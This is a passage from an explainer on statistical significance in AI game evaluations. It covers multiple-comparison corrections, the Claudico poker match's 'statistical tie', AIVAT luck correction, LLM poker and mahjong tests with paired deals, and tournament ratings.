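Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate it with a trial that compared two treatments for heart attacks on 15 outcomes. These are the five smallest p-values:

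| Position | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0067 | 0.0033 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0100 | 0.0033 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0133 | 0.0033 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0167 | 0.0033 |

The other ten p-values are also above their limits, so three results are significant under Bonferroni and four under Benjamini-Hochberg. The fourth was a reduction in deaths, the trial's most important finding.

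### A design that almost ruled out significance

The most extreme result on a level is a perfect split, in which one model wins all five runs and the other loses all five. Its p-value of 0.0079 is about 111 times the Bonferroni limit, so no result could have passed that correction.

Li and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which allows results to pass as a group. If k pairs have perfect splits, they all have the same p-value, 0.0079, and take the first k places in the ranking of p-values. They pass if 0.0079 is no more than 0.05 × k/697. This requires k to be at least 111, so there could have been 110 perfect splits and still no significant result.

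With ten runs per model, a 10–0 split has a p-value of about 0.00001 and would pass either correction even if no other comparison did. Nine runs each would also be enough. *VideoGameBench* (2025) gave each model only one run per game to save money, so comparing two models on one game always gives p = 1. It defends this choice by reporting that repeated runs of one model on three games varied little.

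Li and colleagues recognise that five runs give too little power. They write that the adjusted p-value for a perfect split rises above 1, but that is the Bonferroni calculation, which multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons (697 × 0.0079 = 5.5). Benjamini-Hochberg also divides by the result's rank when the p-values are sorted from smallest to largest, so the adjusted value depends on how many perfect splits there were.

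The published win rates and examples imply at least 38 perfect splits. For example, Gemini 3 Flash won 24 of its 25 Escape runs, so it must have won all five runs on four of the levels. Both Llama models lost every Escape run, so comparing Gemini 3 Flash with them on those four levels gives eight perfect splits. With 38 perfect splits, the adjusted p-value is 5.5/38, or 0.15, and more splits would lower it. A researcher willing to accept a false discovery rate of 15% could have declared all 38 significant.

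If the models were equally good, all 1,080 possible pairs without the history prompt would produce at most about two perfect splits on average. The count of 38 makes it very hard to believe that the differences are all due to chance, although no single-level test was significant. The count is not a formal test, because one model's five wins can create several perfect splits.

The correction was also stricter than necessary. Heller and Gur (2011), in *False discovery rate controlling procedures for discrete tests*, warn that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can be highly conservative for data like these. *DiscreteFDR* (2019) provides software for less conservative versions, which account for the fact that many tests could never have produced a very small p-value. A pair can have a perfect split only if the two models together won exactly five of their ten runs. If 150 of the 697 pairs did,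 chance would produce about 1.2 perfect splits among them, or 3% of the 38 observed. All 38 might then pass at the 5% level.

The same idea doesn't make any result significant under Bonferroni. *Statistically Significant Pattern Mining with Ordinal Utility* (2020) describes a version of the correction, based on work by Tarone, that ignores tests whose smallest possible p-value is too large to pass. This version would count a perfect split as significant only if at most six pairs had exactly five wins, but at least 38 did.

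### "Noise" and "substantial" differences

Li and colleagues tested the effect of adding recent moves to the prompt on 55 combinations of model and level, and they write that the apparent differences "should be treated as noise at the sample sizes used". Yet they describe the effect sizes for differences between models as "substantial" and practically meaningful. Neither set of tests produced a significant result, so the tests alone can't justify treating the two sets of differences so differently.

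The 55 prompt tests were unlikely to detect even a large effect. If the added history raised a model's win rate on a level from 20% to 60%, five runs under each prompt would give p below 0.05 only 14% of the time, even before correction. It is therefore reasonable not to interpret the difference on any one level. But Li and colleagues also conclude that the models' main difficulty is spatial reasoning rather than memory, which doesn't follow from the lack of significant results.

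The combined results support them better. The six models that tried both prompts won 94 of 900 runs without the history. The published totals imply that they won between 99 and 103 of 900 with it; the exact number is uncertain because four runs have missing logs. If runs are independent, the 95% interval for the average change is roughly −2 to +4 percentage points. A very large average benefit is unlikely, though an increase from 10% to 14% is still possible. o3-mini had nearly two-thirds of the 94 wins, so the average is poor evidence about the weaker models.

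Li and colleagues measure the difference between two models with Cohen's h, which is 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂ for win rates p₁ and p₂. They consider an h of 0.8 large and list examples with an h of at least 2.5. With five runs per model, only a perfect split (five wins against none) reaches 2.5, and its h is always 3.14. The listed examples are therefore the most extreme results possible, and they probably exaggerate the true differences. For example, two models with true win rates of 80% and 20% have an h of 1.29, but they produce a perfect split 11% of the time.

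Li and colleagues also point out that the confidence intervals of some of the best and worst models don't overlap. These intervals are stronger evidence than the list because they combine all five levels of a game, for 25 runs per model. They support a claim that one model did better than another across those levels, but they can't confirm the size of a gap on one level.

Intervals that don't overlap usually indicate a p-value well below 0.05, but they don't account for the number of comparisons. In Zelda, DeepSeek-Chat won 9 of 25 runs and Llama 3.1 405B won none. Their intervals, 20% to 55% and 0 to 13%, don't overlap, and Fisher's test gives p = 0.0016. This difference would fail a Bonferroni correction, because 36 pairs of models and six games lower the limit to 0.05/216, or 0.00023. It would pass Benjamini-Hochberg, because 14 comparisons in Aliens alone have smaller p-values.

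### Getting more from the same runs

Combining the five levels of each game before testing changes the result. Of the 216 comparisons between models without the history prompt, 52 are significant even after Bonferroni correction. Fifteen of these are in Sokoban, where each of the top three models beats each of the five that never won. The top three are still hard to separate from one another. Only one of the 52 significant comparisons is between two of them, in Escape, where Gemini 3 Flash had 24 wins and o3-mini had 11.

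These tests treat the 25 runs as independent, although some levels are harder than others. Because both models played the same levels, this makes the tests conservative for claims about those levels. Claims about new levels of the same game require treating each level as one observation, and five observations are too few for a significant result. Even if one model does better on all five levels, the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

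Testing all 30 levels together is much more powerful. Gemini 3 Flash won at least one run on at least 18 levels, and Llama 3.2 90B won no runs. If the two were equally good, each of those 18 differences would be equally likely to favour either model, so the p-value is at most 2/2¹⁸, or 0.000008. Multiplying by 36 to correct for the number of model pairs gives 0.0003. But Li and colleagues chose the games to cover a range of difficulty, so the result may not carry over to the benchmark's other 112 games.

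A single regression model could use all the runs at once. It would estimate an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each level, and set the log-odds of winning to the difference between them. Each ability estimate would use 150 runs instead of five. Boulderdash would provide no information because no model won it, and Llama 3.2 90B's ability would have no finite estimate unless the analysis limited extreme values. The regression should also let abilities vary by game, since DeepSeek-R3.2 did better than Gemini 3 Flash in RealSokoban but worse in Escape.

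Naming a few comparisons in advance would have helped too. With six tests, the Bonferroni limit is 0.0083, and a perfect split on one level would just pass it. Models with true win rates of 80% and 20% would still produce a perfect split only 11% of the time. If each of the six comparisons covered all 25 runs of a game, the same difference in win rates would be significant more than 90% of the time.

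*Orak* (2025), another video-game benchmark, comes closer to this approach. It compares GPT-4o with only two other models on each of 12 games, for a total of 24 tests. GPT-4o's scores differed from Llama-3.2-3B's in 10 games and from Qwen-2.5-72B's in 7. These counts include games where the scores never varied between runs. *Orak* then compares the models' average scores across the games, treating each game as one observation. A short list of comparisons avoids a large correction only if the researchers choose it before seeing the scores.

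## The poker match that was called a statistical tie

People can also take a non-significant result to mean that two sides are equal. In spring 2015, a Carnegie Mellon University poker program called Claudico played 80,000 hands against four of the world's best professionals and lost by 732,713 chips. Its makers called the result a statistical tie.

The game was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which two players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Each hand is a complete game with its own result. Both players started every hand with 20,000 chips, and the larger of the two forced opening bets, the *big blind*, was 100 chips. Claudico played 20,000 hands against each professional.

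| Professional | Chips won from Claudico | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| Bjorn Li | 529,033 | 26.5 |
| Doug Polk | 213,671 | 10.7 |
| Dong Kim | 70,491 | 3.5 |
| Jason Les | −80,482 | −4.0 |
| All four | 732,713 | 9.2 |

The organisers' announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), reported that the humans' lead fell just short of statistical significance and that the match was therefore a tie. Tuomas Sandholm, who led the Claudico team, called the result "a tremendous achievement".

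Polk wrote, "I wouldn't say that's a tie," in a tweet quoted by Crowe (2015) in *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*, and added that the humans had the edge. Ganzfried, one of Claudico's three creators, partly agreed. In *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015), he calls the result "a relatively decisive win for the humans" that was significant at the 90% level but not at the 95% level.

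### Why 80,000 hands can be a small sample

The professionals won an average of 9.16 chips per hand, or 0.092 big blinds. If the standard deviation of a single hand's result is s big blinds, the average over 80,000 hands has a standard error of s/√80,000, or s/283. For the lead to be significant at the two-sided 5% level, it must be at least 1.96 standard errors, so s must be at most 13.2. If Ganzfried's levels are also two-sided, s was between 13.2 and 15.7.

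A standard deviation of about 14 fits that range, and the published p-value for a later Carnegie Mellon program implies nearly the same figure. With s = 14, the lead is 1.85 standard errors and p is 0.064. The 95% confidence interval runs from Claudico losing 18.9 big blinds per 100 hands to Claudico winning 0.5.

The 80,000 hands are a small sample because the typical swing in one hand is about 150 times the average lead per hand. Detecting that lead is like detecting that a coin lands heads 50.3% of the time. The match gave about as much evidence as 20 games between two players whose true win rates are 70% and 30%.

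At this standard deviation, the professionals needed a lead of about 776,000 chips, 43,000 more than they had. A player can win or lose 20,000 chips in one hand, so reversing two of the largest pots could have changed whether the match was called a tie. In one hand that Ganzfried describes, Claudico put in about three-quarters of its chips and then folded a good hand. It had misjudged the size of the pot because its randomised rounding of an opponent's raise had picked an option with a probability of about 3%.

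### Four players instead of 80,000 hands

The hand is a reasonable unit of analysis for a claim about these four professionals. For a claim about top professionals in general, each player is one observation. The average player won 183,178 chips, and the four totals have a standard deviation of 259,975, so

t = 183,178 / (259,975 / √4) = 1.41.

With four observations, p is about 0.25. The 95% interval for the average professional runs from a loss of 11.5 big blinds per 100 hands to a win of 29.8.

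Even this test assumes that the four totals are independent, but Polk and Les played mirrored cards, as did Kim and Li. Combining each pair leaves two totals, 133,189 and 599,524 chips, and raises p to 0.36. A test with only two observations was very unlikely to give a significant result, however the match went.

The order of the professionals may also be mostly luck. With a standard deviation of 14 big blinds per hand, the totals of equally good players over 20,000 hands would still have a standard deviation of about 198,000 chips. The observed standard deviation of 260,000 is not much larger, so the table is weak evidence that Li played better than Les.

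### A significant lead that stopped being significant

Before the match, Walters and Watts (2015) announced in *Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence* that the design would ensure a scientifically significant outcome, but they did not say how large a lead would count as significant. With a standard deviation of 14 big blinds per hand, a match of 80,000 hands has an 80% chance of a significant result only if one side's true advantage is about 14 big blinds per 100 hands. If the professionals' true advantage was the 9.2 they achieved, a repeat of the match would be significant only 46% of the time.

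At the halfway point, Crowe (2015), in *Human Pros Dominating Poker AI*, reported that a lead of around 600,000 chips "is considered statistically significant", but didn't say who had calculated that threshold or for how many hands. The professionals were ahead by 626,892 chips after 42,100 hands. They finished with a larger lead, which was said not to be significant.

This is possible because the lead that luck can produce grows with the square root of the number of hands.

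| Hands played | Professionals' lead | Lead needed for p = 0.05 | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42,100 | 626,892 | about 563,000 | 0.029 |
| 80,000 | 732,713 | about 776,000 | 0.064 |

The professionals couldn't fairly have claimed victory at halfway either. Testing at halfway and again at the end, and accepting a significant result from either test, would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 8%.

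Their advantage fell from 14.9 big blinds per 100 hands before that point to 2.8 afterwards. Claudico may have improved, since its team removed some very large bets from its strategy during the match. But the difference between the two parts has p = 0.22, so it could easily be luck.

Sandholm also argued that the final lead was less than half of 1% of the $170 million in virtual money bet during the match. This percentage can't show whether the lead was due to luck. If the match had lasted 100 times as long with the same average result, the percentage would stay the same, but the lead would be more than 18 standard errors from zero.

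### What a tie would have required

The significance test checked whether the data could rule out a tie. To check whether the data can rule out a difference large enough to matter, researchers use an *equivalence test*. They first choose a margin, such as five big blinds per 100 hands, and then run two tests, one in each direction, of whether the true difference is smaller than the margin. If each test uses the 5% level, the players count as equivalent only when the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin.

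With a standard deviation of 14, the 90% interval for Claudico's loss runs from 1.0 to 17.3 big blinds per 100 hands. Calling this a tie would require a margin above 17.3, yet Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) write in *AIVAT* that professionals consider even a margin of 9 "huge". The interval also excludes zero, which points to a loss rather than a tie.

No score in this match could have shown that the two sides were within five big blinds of each other, because the interval extends 8.1 big blinds in each direction. Even if both sides had finished with the same number of chips, a difference of eight would have remained plausible. To have an 80% chance of showing this for two equal players, the organisers would have needed about 670,000 hands, or roughly 17 weeks of play at the same pace.

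The best estimate of Claudico's true loss rate was still 9.2 big blinds per 100 hands. A true loss of 18.3 fits the result as well as a true tie does. Someone who thought beforehand that either side could be better, probably by less than ten big blinds per 100 hands, should have finished the match about 95% sure that the professionals were better. They should also have lowered their estimate of the advantage to about 7.4 because the result was so noisy.

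Accounts of the match soon treated "not shown to be worse" as "about as good". Science News correctly explained that the deficit was too small to determine conclusively that Claudico was weaker, but its headline was *Computer program rivals top poker players in complex card game*. Later that year, *Claudico* (Brown and Sandholm, 2015) presented the program as the first that could compete with the top human players of no-limit hold'em.

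### The rematch with Libratus

In January 2017, a newer Carnegie Mellon program, Libratus, played 120,000 hands against four professionals, including Kim and Les. It won by 1,766,250 chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. That is 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Brown and Sandholm (2017) report a p-value of 0.0002, assuming the hands were independent and all had the same distribution of results. This p-value implies a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds per hand.

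The larger margin mattered more than the extra hands. Libratus's win rate would still have given p = 0.003 over 80,000 hands, while the professionals' win rate against Claudico would have given p = 0.023 over 120,000.

Independence is a more reasonable assumption here than for turns in a nuclear crisis, because every hand starts with new cards. It is less safe to assume that the hands were identically distributed, because Libratus's developers had it repair weaknesses every night and the professionals studied it together. The result is an average over changing opponents, though with a p-value this small, modest changes in skill would hardly matter.

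Libratus also beat each professional individually. If each player counts as one observation and only wins and losses matter, winning four out of four gives a two-sided p-value of 2/16, or 0.125. The match is very strong evidence that Libratus beat these four people, but the claim that it would beat other top players also depends on how good these four were.

### Subtracting the luck

Playing more hands reduces the effect of luck, but slowly. AIVAT, which Burch and colleagues introduced, instead estimates how much luck affected each hand and subtracts that estimate from the result.

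Suppose a player has a one-in-five chance of completing a flush with the last card. The analyst estimates that the hand is worth 90 chips to the player if the flush comes and −10 if it doesn't. Before the card, the hand is worth 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × (−10) = 10 chips on average. If the flush comes, the player has been lucky by 80 chips, so the method subtracts 80 from the result. If it doesn't, the method adds 20. The average correction is

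0.2 × (−80) + 0.8 × 20 = 0.

The corrections would still average zero if the estimates were wrong. With estimated values of 50 and −10, they would be −48 and +12, and 0.2 × (−48) + 0.8 × 12 is also zero. The method is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that on average it gives the player's true win rate, although bad estimates remove less luck.

An earlier method, MIVAT, applies this correction only to the cards. AIVAT also applies it to the decisions of any player whose strategy is known, because a program that bluffs at random can get lucky with the timing of its bluffs. It also averages the result over all the private cards the program could have held, weighted by how likely the program was to play each the same way.

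Burch and colleagues tested these methods on a million hands between a weak and a strong program, with starting stacks half as deep as in Claudico's match.

| Method | Standard deviation per hand (big blinds) | Hands needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 13.2 | 100% |
| MIVAT | 10.8 | 67% |
| MIVAT with averaging over possible hands | 8.0 | 37% |
| AIVAT | 4.2 | 10% |

The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so cutting the standard deviation by 68% cuts the hands by 90%. In another experiment, a program played a million hands against itself, so its true advantage was zero. One copy was ahead by 1.9 big blinds per 100 hands when measured by chips won, but by only 0.09 when measured with AIVAT.

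If AIVAT had worked as well on the Claudico match and left the estimate near 9.2, the lead would have been almost six standard errors from zero. The researchers who built another poker program did use it. *DeepStack* (2017) describes matches against 33 professionals, each asked to play 3,000 hands, and reports that AIVAT made significant results possible in matches that short. Without it, the margin of error after 3,000 hands would be about 50 big blinds per 100 hands.

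The method depends on choosing the estimated values before seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026) demonstrated this in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, using 10,000 hands played by Pluribus, a six-player poker program. Since they didn't know its strategy, they corrected only for the cards. By adjusting the values to fit the hands already played, they could make the same data show that Pluribus had lost, with a t-statistic of −95, or that it had won, with a t-statistic of 93. In a separate test, they chose values that made the corrected results vary as little as possible. All 14 players then appeared to have won more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses.

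An analyst who knows which cards fell can choose values that make the corrections favour one player, so the corrections no longer average zero. Kim and Sandholm recommend fixing the values before looking at the cards. They also found that giving less weight to hands with uncertain estimates can reduce the number of hands needed by up to another 43%, but this may introduce some bias.

### Seven language models and 1,000 hands

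In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) ran a much shorter tournament between seven language models. The models played 50 sessions of 20 hands at one table, each starting every session with $1,000 in chips. The paper reports 95% intervals for their total winnings, calculated by bootstrapping (repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results).

| Model | Total winnings (dollars in chips) | 95% interval |
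|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +15,730 | +6,720 to +26,351 |
| Grok 4 | +3,705 | −2,623 to +9,957 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −937 | −6,141 to +4,398 |
| GPT-5.4 | −1,060 | −7,730 to +5,945 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2,095 | −7,240 to +3,205 |
| Qwen3-max | −2,785 | −8,028 to +2,701 |
| Kimi K2 | −12,558 | −18,206 to −6,693 |

Kimi's lower limit appears as −18,206 in the paper's text but as −127,206 in one of its tables. The table's figure must be a mistake, because a model could lose at most $1,000 per session, or $50,000 in all.

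Chips carry over from hand to hand within a session, so the session is a better unit of analysis than the hand. The intervals are about as wide as 50 independent sessions would give. These intervals support the claim that Claude won money and Kimi lost it, but leave open whether Claude was better than Grok. Comparing Claude and Grok session by session gives an average difference of $240 in Claude's favour, with p = 0.06, about the same p-value as for the professionals' lead over Claudico.

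Singla and colleagues call the four models in the middle of the table "statistically a tie". They also say, more accurately, that the tournament can't rank those models with confidence. GPT's interval runs from a loss of $155 per session to a win of $119, so it could be either a clear loser or a clear winner.

Even Claude's interval may be too narrow, because its good and bad sessions came in streaks. It won money in 29 sessions and lost in 21. In a random order, these would form about 25 streaks, but they formed only 15 (p of about 0.003). It finished ahead in all seven sessions from the 34th to the 40th, then behind in nine of the last ten. That p-value overstates the evidence, since the pattern was noticed only after the fact. But if each block of ten sessions counts as one observation, Claude's overall profit has p = 0.12.

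Two details in the paper could explain such streaks. The model versions changed during the 27 days of play, and notes may have carried over between sessions. Singla and colleagues write that every session began with an empty memory, but they attribute one of Claude's best plays to a note it had built up over earlier sessions.

They also tested memory directly, with three models playing ten pairs of sessions, and concluded that it helped GPT, hurt Kimi and left Claude unchanged. None of the differences was significant. Claude's difference had the smallest p-value, 0.087, compared with 0.099 for Kimi and 0.120 for GPT. Claude's average change was smaller, at 42.5 chips against more than 100 for the others, but ten pairs are too few to show that it was zero. The paper is also inconsistent about which condition had the memory. Going by the labels in its results table, the same numbers would mean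 that memory hurt GPT and helped the other two.

Subtracting luck could make the existing hands more informative. The full AIVAT correction needs the probability of each action a model might have taken, but the tournament's logs contain only the chosen actions. Correcting for the cards needs only the known odds of the deck and a set of values fixed in advance. Kim and Sandholm report that earlier researchers used this method in six-player poker with fixed bet sizes and reduced the standard deviation by up to about 18%, which is equivalent to playing about 50% more hands.

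## A mahjong difference that disappeared on shared deals

Subtracting luck from a poker result requires an estimate of what each card was worth. It is simpler to give both players the same cards. Xu (2026) tried this with two mahjong models in *Text Is the Bottleneck*, after a comparison on different deals had suggested that one was better.

Riichi mahjong is a Japanese tile game for four players. A game usually has at least eight hands, and the players are ranked from first to fourth by final score. Xu had small language models each play against three copies of Mortal, a strong mahjong program. Equally skilled players would each average a rank of 2.5, and lower is better. Each test used a block of 25 random seeds, which determined the order of the tiles. The model played every seed four times, once from each seat, for 100 games.

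The models were Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 billion or 2 billion parameters. At each size, one model learned to copy the moves of top human players, and the other learned to copy the moves Mortal would have made in the same positions.

| Model | Trained to copy | Block of seeds | Average rank | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | Humans | 92,000 | 3.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 billion | Mortal | 93,000 | 3.20 | 0.10 |
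| 0.8 billion | Mortal | 92,000 | 3.01 | 0.10 |
| 2 billion | Humans | 94,000 | 3.01 | 0.11 |
| 2 billion | Mortal | 94,000 | 2.95 | 0.11 |

Xu first compared two average ranks, 3.03 and 3.20. In a separate test, the small model trained on Mortal's moves had agreed with Mortal more often than the one trained on human moves, so it should have been the better player. Instead, its average rank was 0.17 worse, which Xu initially took for a real inversion. But the two averages came from different deals, so the standard error of their difference is √(0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.14. The gap was only about 1.2 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.22.

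When the Mortal-trained model played the other model's seeds, its average rank improved from 3.20 to 3.01. This 0.19 change between two sets of deals was larger than the earlier difference between the two models. In the 100 games with shared deals, the Mortal-trained model placed higher than the human-trained model 29 times, lower 30 times and the same 41 times. Its average rank was better by 0.02, with a standard error of 0.12 (p = 1.0).

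The two larger models played the same deals from the start. The Mortal-trained one did better by an average of 0.06 ranks, with a standard error of 0.13 (p = 0.37). Xu prints these differences with opposite signs, +0.02 and −0.06, but the average ranks show that both slightly favour the Mortal-trained model.

The shared deals don't rule out the original difference. The 95% interval for the small models runs from 0.22 ranks in favour of the human-trained model to 0.26 in favour of the other, so a true gap of 0.17 in the original direction is still possible. Xu describes the difference as "undetectable, not zero".

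### How many games pairing saves

Let X and Y be the ranks of two models on a deal, with averages μₓ and μᵧ. The variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = E[((X − μₓ) − (Y − μᵧ))²] = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y).

The last term comes from multiplying out the square. The covariance is the average product of the two deviations. It is zero if the models play separate deals. If they play the same deals and a deal that helps one tends to help the other, the covariance is positive, and subtracting one result from the other removes some of the luck.

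If both models' results have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the difference between them has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) converts this into an effective sample size, with n paired games as informative as n/(1 − ρ) unpaired ones.

Suppose each model's rank has a standard deviation of 1, close to the value in Xu's games, and the correlation on shared deals is 0.5. After 100 games each, the difference in average rank has a standard error of √(2/100) = 0.14 on separate deals and √(1/100) = 0.10 on shared ones. Reaching 0.10 with separate deals would take 200 games each, so sharing the deals halves the number of games needed.

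The table's last column gives the number of games each model needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 ranks. Xu estimates that the small models' difference in agreement with Mortal would produce a gap of about that size.

| Correlation | Standard error after 100 games each | Games each to detect 0.1 ranks |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.16 | 2,040 |
| 0 (separate deals) | 0.14 | 1,570 |
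| 0.28 | 0.12 | 1,130 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 785 |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 157 |

Xu doesn't report the correlation, but the standard errors imply about 0.29 for the small models and 0.26 for the larger ones. At that level, 100 paired games give about as much precision as 140 unpaired ones. That helps, but it can't explain why the gap shrank from 0.17 to 0.02. The replay mattered mostly because it was a second sample, and the first had been unlucky for the Mortal-trained model.

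Playing 1,130 games with both small models would take 34 to 90 hours on Xu's single graphics card. Tests larger than this can still fail to resolve small differences. The developer's page for *Mortal S42*, another version of the program, reports two comparisons of 2,000 games each on shared seeds. The new version led by 0.04 ranks in one and 0.03 in the other, and both 95% intervals included zero.

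Pairing can help far more in other settings. Sharma simulated an economy with and without a basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. The correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. For one measure, income per head, the paired interval was a tenth as wide as the unpaired one. Without pairing, that precision would have required about 100 times as many runs. Sharma's explanation is that the seed largely determined which tax policy the simulated government settled on, and the basic income changed that policy only slightly.

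### Rotating the seats

Xu's games also reduced luck by having the model play each seed from all four seats, so it got each good starting hand once and played against it three times. If the model always made the same moves as Mortal, the four games would be identical apart from who sat where, and it would finish first, second, third and fourth once each. Xu checked this with 32 games between copies of Mortal, which gave exactly eight of each placing.

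A model that plays somewhat differently gets part of this benefit. Xu's best player, a small network that read the board directly instead of as text, chose Mortal's move 94.7% of the time and averaged 2.51 over 1,000 games. Treating the games as independent gives a standard error of 0.036, but grouping the four games from each seed gives 0.028. Good and bad luck partly cancelled within each group, so the 1,000 games were as informative as about 1,650 independent ones.

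That precision was enough for the equivalence test that the poker match against Claudico could never have passed. Xu chose a margin of 0.10 ranks before reading the results, and the 90% interval, from 2.46 to 2.56, lies within 0.10 of the 2.50 that equal players would average. The network had learned from Mortal, though, so the result shows that it copied Mortal well enough to match it, not that it would do as well against other opponents.

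Switching seats also prevents a bias that more games would not remove. *Adapting Rules of Official International Mahjong for Online Players* (2026) compared rankings of mahjong programs when seats were fixed and when they were switched. The rankings differed because players who move earlier have an advantage.

### When shared deals stop mattering

Two models that start with the same tiles soon make different moves. In mahjong, a player can claim another player's discard to complete a set of tiles, called a *meld*. Claiming a discard often skips other players' turns, so everyone may draw different tiles from then on, even though the tiles lie in the same order. One extra meld early in a hand can make the rest of that hand almost unrelated to the same hand in the other model's game.

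*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in epidemic simulations. Two runs with the same seed draw the same sequence of random numbers. But if one run uses a number that the other doesn't need, such as one that decides whether an extra person gets infected, the runs use all later numbers for different purposes and quickly lose most of their correlation.

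Their solution gives every type of decision its own stream of random numbers and matches the draws by person and time step. For some applications, this reduced the number of simulations needed more than tenfold. A mahjong tournament could similarly give each seat its own stack of tiles, so that one player's meld would not change what the others draw later.

Even this would leave luck that depends on how the game develops. Thomas (2011), in *Variance Decomposition and Replication In Scrabble*, simulated Scrabble games with a repeatable order of letter tiles. The tile order accounted for about as much of the variance in scores as the patterns of words formed on the board. Sharing the tile order in Scrabble would therefore leave about half of that variance.

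Language models usually pick each word at random from several likely ones, so the same model may play the same deal differently twice. Xu avoided this by having the model always pick the most likely word, but tournaments that use a company's model over the internet may not be able to control this randomness fully.

If the correlation falls to zero, pairing doesn't make the comparison more precise, but it does almost no harm. If the correlation is negative, pairing makes the comparison less precise, as in the first row of the table above. This could happen if an aggressive model tends to score well on the deals where a cautious one scores badly.

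### Why melds were easier to measure than ranks

The two small models did differ in style over the same 100 shared games. The Mortal-trained one averaged 3.3 melds per game, compared with 2.2 for the human-trained one (p < 0.001).

The difference in melds is easy to detect because it is large compared with the variation between games. If the number of melds in a game follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average, the difference between the two models has a standard deviation of √(3.3 + 2.2) = 2.3 melds per game. The observed difference of 1.1 is almost half of that. The expected difference in rank is 0.1, about a twelfth of its standard deviation of 1.2. An 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about 36 shared games for melds and 1,130 for rank.

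A model can choose whether to meld several times in every game, but its final rank is a single number that also depends on the tiles and three opponents. The effects of a playing style can also offset each other. The Mortal-trained model won more hands than the human-trained model, 1.81 per game against 1.55 (p = 0.02). However, in 80% of its games it discarded a tile that let an opponent win, compared with 75% for the human-trained model, though this difference was not significant.

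Agreement with Mortal was easy to measure because both models chose a move in the same 5,000 test positions. The Mortal-trained model matched Mortal in 76.8% of them, compared with 74.3% for the other. The p-value for this difference is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, calculated as if the positions were independent, although some came from the same game.

Xu compared the number of melds game by game rather than counting each meld as an independent observation, so the comparison has 100 pairs of counts however many melds there were.

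Xu warns that none of the section's many tests corrects for multiple comparisons. The difference in melds would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests, but the difference in hands won would not remain significant after a correction for three. Xu also trained each model only once. The games show that these two models play differently, but a second training run on the same human moves might also have produced a model that melds often.

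### Twelve models on 20,206 pairs of deals

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) used paired deals in a much larger tournament. A program generated the rules of 50 two-player card betting games, so the models could not have learned them in training. Twelve language models played each other, though not every pair met.

The models played each deal twice, swapping seats the second time. Shadarevian and colleagues kept only complete pairs, which left 20,206 pairs, or 40,412 play-throughs. A play-through without its partner would have left the luck of the deal in the results. If two models play identically, whatever one wins from the first seat it loses from the second, and the total is exactly zero. In 59 of the 600 combinations of a model and a set of rules, every pair cancelled out.

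The ranking gives each model a rating in chips, and the difference between two ratings predicts the average winnings when those models meet. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling whole pairs of deals. Llama 3.3 70B came last by a wide margin, with a rating of −2.56. The table gives the ratings they recalculated without it.

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Opponents | Pairs of deals |
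|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.50 | +0.30 to +0.70 | 3 | 530 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.41 | +0.32 to +0.50 | 10 | 2,066 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.40 | +0.20 to +0.61 | 3 | 500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.35 | +0.28 to +0.43 | 10 | 4,525 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.20 | 0.00 to +0.39 | 5 | 680 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.18 | +0.07 to +0.29 | 8 | 1,759 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.06 | −0.14 to +0.01 | 7 | 3,980 |
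| Gemma 4 31B | −0.17 | −0.25 to −0.09 | 8 | 4,217 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.35 | −0.44 to −0.27 | 7 | 3,980 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.66 | −0.74 to −0.58 | 8 | 4,205 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.79 | −0.88 to −0.70 | 7 | 4,014 |

The order is the same as in the full ranking, except that the two Claude models were tied there. Seven of the ten neighbouring pairs in the table have overlapping intervals, including all five among the top six models. The three exceptions are Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma and DeepSeek, and DeepSeek and Flash-Lite.

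The order of two systems can be fairly clear even when their intervals overlap. Flash-Lite leads Qwen by 0.13 chips, about two standard errors if the errors in the two ratings are independent, so those two are probably in the right order. The top four are much harder to rank. Astra beat GPT-5.4 by only 0.02 chips per deal and lost to Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.05.

Astra's first place depends on 100 pairs of deals against Claude Fable 5.1, which it won by an average of 0.84 chips. Its rating is the average of each opponent's rating plus Astra's margin over that opponent, weighted by the number of deals:

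[260 × (0.41 + 0.02) + 170 × (0.35 − 0.05) + 100 × (0.20 + 0.84)] / 530 = 0.50.

Without the games against Fable, and with the other ratings unchanged, the result would be 0.38, just behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

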